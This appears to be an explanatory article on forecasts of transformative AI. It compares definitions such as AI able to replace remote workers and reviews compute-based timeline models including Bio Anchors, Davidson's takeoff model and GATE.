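# Timelines to transformative AI, measured by when AI can replace remote workers

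## What forecasters mean by AI that can replace remote workers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI companies, research groups, economists and traders on prediction markets estimate when it will arrive, and they call these estimates "timelines". A timeline is a probability distribution over years, although in conversation people usually give a single date. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, shows how widely the estimates differ. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought perhaps two or three years were left before AI surpassed almost all humans at almost everything, while the economist William Nordhaus thought more than a century might remain.

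That gap exists partly because people disagree about the evidence and partly because they are predicting different events under the same name. To reduce the second problem, many forecasters now estimate when AI could do nearly all the work that people do remotely, through a computer. But forecasters define this milestone in at least half a dozen ways, and the choice of definition can move a forecast by years.

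### A definition by consequences

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written in May 2016 when Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky roughly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term that classified AI systems by their impact, regardless of whether they resembled human minds.

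He knew that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which any of three kinds of system would satisfy. The first is AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit with driving such a transition. The second is AI that could perform the tasks behind most full-time jobs worldwide, or behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition by itself. He kept the term looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can, because AI might change the world through a few domains while lacking many human abilities.

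Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. They had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" and pictured something of that size, which is far smaller than what Open Philanthropy meant. To show the scale Open Philanthropy had in mind, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. In his charts, the change that followed the first industrial revolution is much larger than anything that followed the Black Death or the two world wars.

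Even a reader who knows that "transformative" means a change as large as the Industrial Revolution cannot easily judge whether a forecast has come true. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objected to Karnofsky's examples that AI that outperforms people in many jobs is easy to picture, but it is unclear what it would take for such an advance to cause a change on that scale. Economic growth doesn't settle whether a change is large enough. The world economy almost tripled during the eighty years that historians commonly give to the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, and grew roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. Someone could argue from those figures that computers have already brought about a comparable transition. Muehlhauser's charts support the opposite conclusion, so careful people can disagree about whether such a transition has already happened.

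Cotra, another of Karnofsky's colleagues, later defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if everyone used it wherever it was profitable. This is more precise, but it leaves out AI that changes who holds power without changing growth, which Karnofsky had meant to include. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a think-tank report for European policymakers, found definitions in the literature that ranged from effects AI already has to Karnofsky's, and settled for "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". That may be precise enough for a policy report, but if a forecaster gives 30% by 2035, someone in 2035 has to be able to tell whether it happened. A definition that depends on what people eventually credit AI with can only be judged later, by historians.

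### Why remote work became the substitute

*AI Timelines* (2023) is a written dialogue, moderated by Oliver Habryka, between Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. All three had spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines, and each gave a probability distribution for the year in which AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. The wording came from one of Cotra's slide decks. Habryka called it reasonably well defined but very far from perfect, and he suspected that this event would come later than the one most people have in mind when they give their timelines.

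The wording appeals to forecasters partly because AI can fit the description without robots. In a fully remote job, every task goes through a computer. The worker uses a screen, a keyboard and a microphone, and software can use the same channels. Forecasters therefore don't have to estimate how fast factories could build robots that lay bricks or change dressings.

Remote work also includes AI research. Kokotajlo mainly pictured future AI as a remote-working OpenAI engineer that thinks at ten times human speed, and much of his argument with Cotra was about how much such a system would speed up AI development. An AI that can do all remote jobs can do most of what AI researchers do, so this definition also brings in Karnofsky's concern with automated science. Erdil agrees that research counts as remote work, but because a researcher's job is messy, he doesn't expect AI to automate it much sooner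 than remote work in general.

The standard estimate of how much US work can be done remotely, and so of the wages at stake, comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020). Dingel and Neiman wrote it in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic to find out how much of the economy could continue under social distancing. Using two surveys of working conditions covering almost 1,000 US occupations, they excluded every occupation with a feature that rules out working from home. For instance, they excluded an occupation if most respondents worked outdoors every day, if the average respondent used email less than once a month, or if operating vehicles, handling objects or dealing directly with the public was very important to the work. The remaining occupations account for 37% of US jobs and, because those jobs pay better than the rest, 46% of US wages.

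That 46% is an upper bound, because the filter excludes jobs that can't be done at home but keeps those that are merely difficult to do there. Dingel and Neiman classified 98% of America's roughly 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home. That looked sensible in the spring of 2020, when schools were teaching online, but classifying teachers as unable to work from home would lower the 37% by about six percentage points. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day.

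Forecasters switch between two sets of jobs. The 2023 question is about jobs that are *currently* fully remote, while Dingel and Neiman's figure is for jobs that *could* be remote ("remotable", in the forecasters' jargon), including primary-school teaching. An AI that could replace every remote programmer and bookkeeper but could not keep a primary-school class's attention might meet the standard for the first set but not the second. The participants in *AI Timelines* used both phrases, apparently without intending a distinction.

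Erdil converted the 46% into dollars. Wages make up about 60% of US output, which puts remotable work at around $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so simple scaling gives $30 trillion worldwide, which he cut to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. (Dingel and Neiman found that countries with less than a third of US income per head may have only half as many.) By the same arithmetic, total wages worldwide are about $64 trillion, so remotable work accounts for a little under a third of them. Karnofsky's 2016 definition required more than half, so AI that did all remote work and nothing else would fall short of his wage threshold. Forecasters who treat AI that can replace remote workers as equivalent to transformative AI are relying on what that AI would go on to do, above all in research.

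This measure can also lag behind transformative AI. Cotra compared the first transformative systems she expected to grizzly bears, which catch salmon by evolved instinct. An AI trained directly on machine-learning engineering might be superb at it but strangely poor at picking up unfamiliar work. Such a system could greatly speed up AI research before AI reached the 99% threshold, which is why Cotra preferred the term "transformative AI" to "AGI".

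### The thresholds compared

A "drop-in remote worker" is an AI agent that an employer can put into a job as it would a new remote employee, without rebuilding its processes. The phrase became popular through *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected chatbots to have given way by then to "something that looks more like an agent, like a coworker" (quoted in Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024).

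How much of the economy's work the thing must be able to do is unclear, and people with a stake in the answer have noticed. Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, has a question titled *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, which resolves to yes if the public learns that some company has created roughly what the essay describes, even if only its own staff use it. One commenter there wondered whether this meant a general-purpose worker or just a software engineer, which would be much easier. A second quoted Aschenbrenner's line that AI would automate "basically all cognitive jobs" and couldn't tell whether that was the same prediction or a stronger one. A third expected that companies would have to reorganise their daily work to get good decisions out of the models, in which case the worker isn't really drop-in. (A fourth pointed out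 that the idea was Cotra's to begin with.)

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses a series of increasingly advanced milestones, most of which concern work inside AI companies. Its older milestone, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, was a "superhuman coder" that could finish the coding tasks of AI research thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The newer one, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is the Automated Coder, which represents full automation of coding, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A more advanced milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's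 best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is more advanced still. It is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it can automate all white-collar work.

Asking what a company would prefer is useful because it combines speed, cost, reliability and awkwardness into one choice, so nobody has to weigh them separately. But no company will ever face that choice, so an outsider can't observe the answer. One reader of the AI Futures Project complained that he still couldn't tell which stage of AI progress the Automated Coder was supposed to mark. He proposed watching for when a company's spending on AI approaches what it pays its software engineers. Another reader objected that "virtually all cognitive tasks" means little until somebody defines "virtually".

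The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and forecasters with strong track records. Its June 2026 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In the table, a dash means that the short wording in common use leaves the matter open.

| Threshold | Whom the AI must match | On what share of work | At what cost | Capability or use |
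|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages test | Whoever does the work now | Most full-time jobs worldwide, or over half of world wages | About the cost of employing people | Capability |
| The 99% question in *AI Timelines* | The people now in the jobs | 99% of currently fully remote jobs | – | Capability |
| Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker | A remote colleague | Disputed: one kind of job, or nearly all cognitive jobs | – | Capability, with little adjustment by the employer |
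| Erdil's full automation of remote work | Remote workers as a whole | All of it | AI revenue on the scale of the wage bill, about $20 trillion a year | Mostly use |
| Automated Coder | A company's software engineers | Coding at a leading AI company | Implicit in the company's preference | Capability |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human researchers, working without AI | AI research at one company | Implicit in the company's preference | Capability |
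| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | – | Capability |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | A professional at the 90th percentile | Every mainly non-physical occupation | – | Capability |

Erdil writes about AI becoming *capable* of automating remote work, but he dates the event by the year AI revenue reaches the wage bill, or the year the world has enough computing power to run that many AI workers. Both measures track work that AI actually does.

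In the column on shares, "every", "99%" and "virtually all" differ more than they seem to, because the hard cases are in the last few percent. Other definitions use lower shares. One on Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, defines AGI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A reader there doubted that anyone knows which jobs those are. A psychiatrist, for example, performs no physical tasks but would still be very hard to replace with a machine that says the same things. If "knowledge work" means work that needs only knowledge, there may be less of it than people think.

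Whether the share counts jobs or tasks also matters a great deal. If AI could do 99% of the tasks in every remote job, but the remaining 1% differed from job to job, it would nearly pass a test that counts tasks but could not replace any worker.

Cost is the condition that forecasters most often leave out. Under several of these wordings, an AI that does a job perfectly for ten times the salary counts as capable, even though no employer would use it. The omission could matter in practice. Erdil expects AI to become slower and more expensive as its work becomes more agentic, and he thinks the first systems able to do all remote work will need at least as much computing power as the brains they replace.

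### From automatable to automated

An accountant at a firm with a few hundred small-business clients reconciles bank records with the books, prepares tax returns, chases clients for receipts, decides how to handle transactions that fit no category, answers queries from the tax authority and signs the accounts. Dingel and Neiman classify 88% of jobs in her occupational group, business and financial, as possible to do from home.

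Some of an accountant's tasks become automatable when AI can reconcile the books and draft the returns well enough and cheaply enough. Her firm still needs her for everything else and may give her twice as many clients. Whether it then employs fewer accountants or more depends on how many new clients the lower price attracts.

Her job becomes automatable when AI can do all of it, including noticing that a client's figures look odd and knowing when to ask. This is much harder than a list of tasks suggests. If one client's file takes twenty steps, the AI gets each step right 98% of the time, and nobody checks the work, then it gets the whole file right about two times in three (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), assuming the errors are independent. To get 98% of files right, it needs 99.9% accuracy on each step. An AI that gets nearly every step right can therefore still be some years from being able to do the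 job.

A remote worker's job is automated when her firm has handed it to an AI. To do that, someone has to give the AI access to clients' records, find an insurer who will cover its mistakes, persuade the clients to accept the change, and wait out her notice period. Another firm may do this three years later, or may go out of business because it didn't.

The occupation of accountant is gone only when nobody pays a person to be an accountant. A small number could stay in work indefinitely because a law requires a qualified human's signature or because some clients like talking to a human accountant.

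Forecasters disagree about how long these gaps will be, even when they agree about the technology. In *AI Timelines*, Erdil expected a delay of a few years, perhaps as long as a decade, even for perfect digital copies of productive human workers, because people wouldn't start using them at once. Kokotajlo thought that AI companies would put AI engineers to work internally long before the wider economy did, and that by then AI could do much of the tedious work of fitting the technology into a business. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* similarly argues for a short gap. Companies were slow to adopt computers partly because they first had to hire people to run them, whereas an AGI could start integrating itself with a customer's systems the day after the contract was signed. The post treats regulation as the strongest argument for a long gap, but notes that it has delayed even Waymo's driverless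 cars by only about five years.

In the comments under the dialogue, Kokotajlo put several such events in order. He expected AI to gain the ability to do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023 first, then the ability to overpower humanity, then the ability to do 99% of *all* 2023 tasks, including physical ones. The actual automation of 99% of all those tasks would come last. His best guess was that the first three would happen in the same year, possibly in the same month. He placed the ability to overpower humanity second because he thought it required a general agent that can do difficult and novel research, but not robots good enough for every trade. He placed actual automation last because there won't be enough computing power to fill all the jobs at once, employers don't dismiss people overnight, and somebody has to build the robots.

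Kokotajlo estimated that AI research would be automated about one day after it became possible to automate it, unless people deliberately slowed things down. A reader called this wildly optimistic, writing that complying with redundancy law alone would take about six months in most places and that the history of industry suggested a decade, give or take five years. Part of this disagreement is a misunderstanding, since Kokotajlo meant a few AI companies that would already have handed over most of their research by then, while the reader meant business at large. But if Kokotajlo's ordering is anywhere near right, the danger he worries about would arrive before employment figures moved much, so those figures would give little warning of it.

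### Reading a forecast

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. It needn't be the most likely single year, and the forecaster may still see a serious chance that the event happens much earlier. It can also differ from the end date of a scenario the forecaster writes. During the dialogue, Kokotajlo wrote a quarter-by-quarter scenario that ended in superintelligence in late 2026, and he later had to explain that it was a thought experiment and that his median had been 2027.

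The spread around a forecaster's median is often more useful to a planner than the median itself. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years, but Cotra also gave a 25% chance to a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's median and 15% to one at least as slow as Erdil's. She said it is hard to argue someone from 25% to 50% because so little evidence separates the two, a factor of three in odds. Erdil gave a one-in-three chance that the event would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Two years later his median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten. Some forecasters give no median. In 2016 Karnofsky claimed only that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, which was enough for deciding where to give money.

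Many forecasts also carry a condition that other people tend to omit when they repeat them. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they added "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they called for such a slowdown in the same post. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will, and expects a slowdown to push arrival past 2027. Her overall probability of arrival by the end of 2027 is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so her median moves beyond 2027 although her view of the technology is the same. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo acknowledged assuming that governments and companies wouldn't delay things by more than a year, while another participant had included regulation and public-relations worries in a general allowance for things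 being slow, so their dates were not quite comparable.

A forecast can also be conditional on AGI arriving by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's median year for its experts, 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and whose median is 2050 if it does arrive, thinks there is only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

Two forecasters can expect the same course of events and still publish different dates. Suppose both expect AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 2030 regardless of cost, to do them for less than a human wage in 2032, to be doing most remote work in practice in 2037, and to leave no more than a remnant of the old occupations by 2050. If one answers the question from the 2023 dialogue and the other measures automation by revenue, as Erdil does, the first will say 2030 and the second will say 2037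 or later. A journalist could mistake that gap for a disagreement about what will happen. Forecasters can also give the same date while disagreeing about nearly everything that leads up to it, as when one gives 2030 for an Automated Coder and another gives 2030 for full automation of remote work.

Comparing one person's forecasts over time also requires checking whether the definition changed. In 2023, Erdil's median was 40 years until 99% of currently fully remote jobs would be automatable. It fell to 30 years in a later comment, for "complete" automation, and to 20 years in 2025, for "full" automation. Since the wording became harder to satisfy as the median fell, his views probably changed at least as much as the numbers did. If the wording had become easier to satisfy, the shorter timelines might have reflected only the new definition.

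Forecasts also depend on who judges the outcome. The Manifold question on drop-in remote workers resolves according to Aschenbrenner's verdict if he gives one, and a commenter pointed out that he has some incentive to confirm his own prediction. One trader replied that his probability would drop from about 60% to about 50% if the question's author were the judge.

In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil's forecast also depended on how much of the work he took AI to be doing. He was asked how likely AGI by 2027 would be if Kokotajlo's scenario reached the point where AI did basically all the work at an AI company, and he said 95%. Cotra was surprised, because she had understood that the AI did only the research and humans still managed it. Erdil answered that on that reading he would be far below 95%, and might not raise his estimate at all from the 30% he had given for the previous stage of the scenario.

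## Estimates from the computing power needed for training

The oldest way to estimate when AI could do a person's job is to ask when computers will be powerful enough. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted that machines would match it by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and each arrived at the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Later forecasters estimate the total computation needed to train an AI system, since a modern system acquires most of its abilities in training. Training is a one-off expense, so forecasters can compare its cost with what developers will be able to afford.

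### How the calculation works

The forecaster first estimates the requirement, R. This is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a system that passes the chosen threshold, using the algorithms of some base year. She then projects how much a developer can put into its largest training run. That depends on how much money the developer spends, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how far better algorithms stretch each FLOP. The product of the three is called effective compute:

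C(t) = spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) × algorithmic efficiency(t)

The forecast date is the first year in which C(t) reaches R. If each factor grows by a constant multiple every year, and g is the product of those multiples, the wait is

years = log(R / C₀) ÷ log(g)

where C₀ is the effective compute of the largest run today.

Suppose C₀ is 10^27 FLOP and R is 10^32 FLOP. Suppose also that each year spending grows by a factor of 2.5, a dollar buys a third more FLOP, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Then g is about 10 and the wait is five years. If R is really ten times larger, the wait is six years. Much of the method's appeal is that a tenfold error in R, the hardest number to estimate, changes the forecast by only a year.

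This tolerance disappears when growth slows. Suppose that after five years developers can't raise their spending, and algorithms improve more slowly because researchers get less new computing power for experiments. If g falls from 10 to 2, each further factor of ten takes 3.3 years instead of one.

| Requirement (FLOP) | Wait if growth stays at 10× a year | Wait if growth falls to 2× after five years |
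|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 10^32 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 10^33 | 6 years | 8 years |
| 10^34 | 7 years | 12 years |
| 10^36 | 9 years | 18 years |

In practice forecasters put a probability distribution on R, and the calculation turns it into a distribution over dates.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra circulated a draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, that became the standard forecast of its kind. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the day, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and nobody knew how much more a transformative system would need. Cotra based her estimates on reference points, or anchors, from biology. One was all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution, since evolution eventually produced the human brain. For her more central anchors, she assumed a neural network that needs about as much computing power to run as a human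 brain does, and estimated how much computation it would take to train.

The computing power needed for training depends on what Ajeya Cotra called the horizon length, roughly how long the system has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Training compute is the compute needed to run the network for one second, multiplied by the number of training examples and the length of each example in seconds. For the same number of examples, a system that learns from twelve-day projects needs about a million times as much compute as one that learns from one-second tasks.

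Epoch AI explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the resulting median as 2050, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, gives 2053. By 2022, Cotra had moved her personal forecast earlier, to 2040.

Critics at the time mostly attacked the anchors, which do look strange. The retrospective argues that they hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. The larger error was in the growth rate. Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6 times a year. When John Crox checked the forecast in 2025 against Epoch's data for the preceding five years, he found that it had grown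 10.7 times a year. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but she expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by 30% a year and it rose by 200%.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this number than on any other main component. Her chief source was a study of six image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She used a lower rate because she thought progress on a narrow task with a clear benchmark would overstate progress towards a transformative system. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, which by then included matching AlexNet, because researchers have already found most of the simple improvements for easy tasks.

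Because the effect compounds, a system that would have taken 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would take about 7×10^33 by 2030 at Cotra's rate of progress, but about 2×10^30 at the observed rate, a difference of more than four thousand times. Her model used a single number for the rate instead of a range, so its distribution of dates did not account for error in the rate. It gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, criticised the report for this about two years after it appeared.

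### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate version of her model in 2023. Chips and algorithms improve at a steady pace in Cotra's model regardless of spending, whereas in Davidson's they improve faster when research budgets grow. Those budgets grow as AI becomes more valuable, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

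His other main change was to let AI do part of the work before it can do all of it. He estimated that an AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. He counted AI as able to perform a task if an employer could profitably hand it over after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. In the simulation, AI takes over some of the research into chips and algorithms before it can perform every task, so effective compute crosses that gap faster.

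Davidson's median training requirement for full automation was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which puts the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP. According to the retrospective, his changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With his best-guess settings, the online version of his model reached full automation around 2040. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement by a factor of about three million, to 3×10^29 FLOP, and changed two other settings, which moved the date about twelve years earlier, to mid-2028.

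Crox's 2025 recalculation gave a mean date of 2030. He changed two inputs to Davidson's model, although the retrospective attributes the result to only one of them, Epoch's growth figures. Those figures alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also reduced the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 2×10^32, which alone moved the date to 2032. He based the lower requirement on his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and worked upwards from there using Davidson's estimates of the gaps. Together, the two changes gave late 2028 in his central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one.

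The 2.5% is a guess, as Crox said, and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Davidson's model needs an estimate of the share of cognitive work AI could readily do at a given moment, and no tool exists to measure that. The agreement between the corrected model and other recent forecasts is therefore weaker support than it seems, because although the growth rates came from data, much of the remaining change came from one person's impression of how useful AI was in 2024.

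### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds the same calculation into a model of the world economy. The first part of the model turns investment into effective compute. It makes rapid expansion disproportionately expensive, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build, and depreciates computing hardware by around 30% a year. The second part turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. The third turns automation into economic output, some of which goes back into chips and research.

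The second part matters most for timelines. The user chooses T, the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and a gap of Δ powers of ten. Below T/10^Δ, the automated share stays at its starting value, f₀. Between there and T, it rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, C:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ

If full automation requires 10^35 FLOP (T), the gap is five orders of magnitude, and 10% of tasks are automated at the start, then new automation begins at 10^30 FLOP and each further factor of ten adds 18 percentage points. At 10^32 FLOP, AI could do 46% of tasks. In GATE, however, tasks can become automatable well before they are automated, because the simulated economy uses AI for a task only where the gain is worth the computing power, and it has only as many digital workers as its chips can run.

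GATE produces curves for world output, investment, the largest training run and the share of tasks automated, rather than a single headline date. The curves depend on the settings, which a user can change with sliders or by loading presets taken from the middle or the extremes of the published estimates. Any date quoted from GATE therefore depends on the chosen values of T and Δ. T is the chief weakness, because the paper lists the compute required for automation among its highly uncertain inputs.

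GATE is also a poor fit for questions about remote work, because it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. If AI can do 46% of tasks, that might include nearly all remote work or only half of it. A benevolent planner decides all investment and has perfect foresight unless the user chooses otherwise. The model doesn't limit training data, which, according to the paper, could make automation come too soon. But it also leaves out what AI might do for research in general, so it may underestimate economic growth. Users can make the planner unsure whether full automation is possible, but in the simulated world it always is. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, disagreed substantially with its modelling choices and thought this might be because he held different empirical views.

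### Why the 2023 forecasts differed

Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models of this kind when they gave their forecasts in *AI Timelines* in November 2023. In 2020, Kokotajlo had compared about half a dozen forecasting methods, including polling AI scientists and extrapolating world output, and judged this one the best. Although they started from similar models, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years until AI could replace workers in 99% of fully remote jobs, and Cotra's was 13. Erdil, who had worked on newer versions of Davidson's model, gave 40.

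Kokotajlo's estimate of the training requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's, partly because he had become much less enthusiastic about comparisons with the human brain. He doubted that getting from GPT-4 to the fast remote-working engineer he had in mind would take ten years and 10,000 times as much training compute. Cotra replied that a factor of 10,000 was less than two generations of GPT models and sounded roughly right to her. It is unclear whether they disagreed more about the requirement or the timing. A 10,000-fold increase takes ten years if effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, but only about four if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

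They had also disagreed about how much of the training must consist of long tasks. In 2020 Cotra had put most of her probability on medium and long horizons. Kokotajlo thought that a system could learn mostly from very short tasks, such as predicting the next word, with a small amount of long-task training at the end. He suggested 100 trillion one-moment examples and 100 million examples lasting a million seconds each. If a moment is one second, each set contains 10^14 seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks doubles the total. If all 100 trillion examples were a million seconds long, the total would be a million times that of the short examples alone. By 2023 Cotra had largely adopted his view, which helps explain why her forecast was so much earlier than the one in her 2020 report. She still expected to need larger models and more tinkering than he did, because of weaknesses in learning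 and reliability.

Much of the remaining gap came from when they expected growth in spending to slow. AI companies had been training on what Cotra called "essentially chump change", so they could scale up quickly by buying a larger share of existing chips. She expected single training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, progress would depend on building more data centres, chip factories and the factories that equip them. She gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace people in 99% of remote jobs before this slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. As in the right-hand column of the table above, a requirement slightly beyond that point can be met many years later than one slightly before it, so a modest disagreement about the requirement can produce medians that are far apart.

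Erdil disagreed mostly about the method. He said that if he fully accepted a compute-based model, his forecast would be roughly the same as Cotra's. But he gave only a 50% chance that, looking back in 30 years, he would say something like Davidson's model had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If scaling didn't work, he saw no other clear route to AGI and defaulted to much longer timescales. Splitting the weight this way can make the median much later. For example, if the compute model gives a 90% chance of arrival within 40 years and the alternative gives 10%, weighting them equally gives a 50% chance, so the median is 40 years.

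Cotra thought 50% was too low. "More compute will help" covers many possibilities, from agents built out of language models to simulating evolution, and she thought its record was good. She said Moravec was looking "super good". Erdil pointed out that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the brain in about 22 years, and that Cotra's own forecast implied about 49. Erdil had also thought the evolution anchor was a solid upper bound on the computation required, until he noticed that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate, so evolution on Earth might, by luck, have needed unusually little computation. The correction turned out to be unimportant when he worked through it, but he took the episode as a reason not to trust his own reasoning about such models too far.

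Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, also rejected Cotra's method, but he concluded that AI would come sooner than she estimated. He argued that if existing methods wouldn't produce it until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Erdil and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens if scaling fails. The compute models can't resolve this disagreement because they describe only the case where scaling succeeds.

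In Erdil's median scenario, training runs would reach 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP in five to ten years and then run into supply limits, and individual AI companies might have revenue of around $30 billion a year by 2033. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. By 2026, then, one company's annual rate of spending on computing already exceeded the revenue Erdil thought such a company might have in 2033. This counts against his view of how fast the industry would grow, but it is weaker evidence about his main claim, that even 10^30 FLOP would not be enough for AI to replace people at most tasks. He based that claim largely on doubts that such systems would cope with unfamiliar work.

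### What training compute can still show

No one can measure the training compute required for an AI to replace remote workers, R, until a system can do so. Until then, training runs can only rule out values. If a system trained with 10^28 effective FLOP can't do the job, R is higher than that with those methods. Suppose a forecaster thought R was equally likely to fall anywhere from 10^26 to 10^36 on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 10^31. After failures up to 10^28, her median rises to 10^32. Effective training compute has grown 100-fold, but her median estimate of R has also risen tenfold. A forecaster can therefore reasonably keep saying "five years away" for a year or two, but not indefinitely.

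Researchers can measure the supply side, but less exactly than the formula suggests. GATE cites studies finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months, so algorithms become 1.7 to 2.5 times as efficient each year. Crox used a factor of three. Over five years, the lowest of these rates gives a gain of about 14 times and the highest about 240. This gap changes the estimated date by only a little over a year in the fast-growth case, but by several years if spending stops growing.

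Growth in spending must slow at some point. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's continued at that rate, it would pass $600 billion in two years and $2.5 trillion in three. There may also be technical limits. GATE cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips severely limits training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP, however many chips a company buys. These limits apply to physical operations, so algorithmic progress could still raise effective compute after physical growth stopped.

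A company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. GPT-4.5 cost an estimated $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Companies spend the rest on experiments, other models and inference, which means running models they have already trained.

The training compute required also depends on how much compute the model uses at inference. A model that spends longer on a problem, or tries many answers and picks the best, can do things that would otherwise require a larger training run. GATE accounts for this by multiplying training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is how many times more inference compute the system uses and m is usually between 1 and 2. With m at 2, a model trained on 10^30 FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained on 10^31. Most single techniques can replace a factor of 10 to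 100 in training compute, and combinations rarely replace more than a few powers of ten.

The developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model is used. An AI worker that costs 50 cents an hour to run would cost $50 an hour if it needed 100 times as much computing power for inference. If the threshold for replacing remote workers includes cost, the date therefore depends on the computing power needed for inference as well as training. The original Bio Anchors calculation tracked only training.

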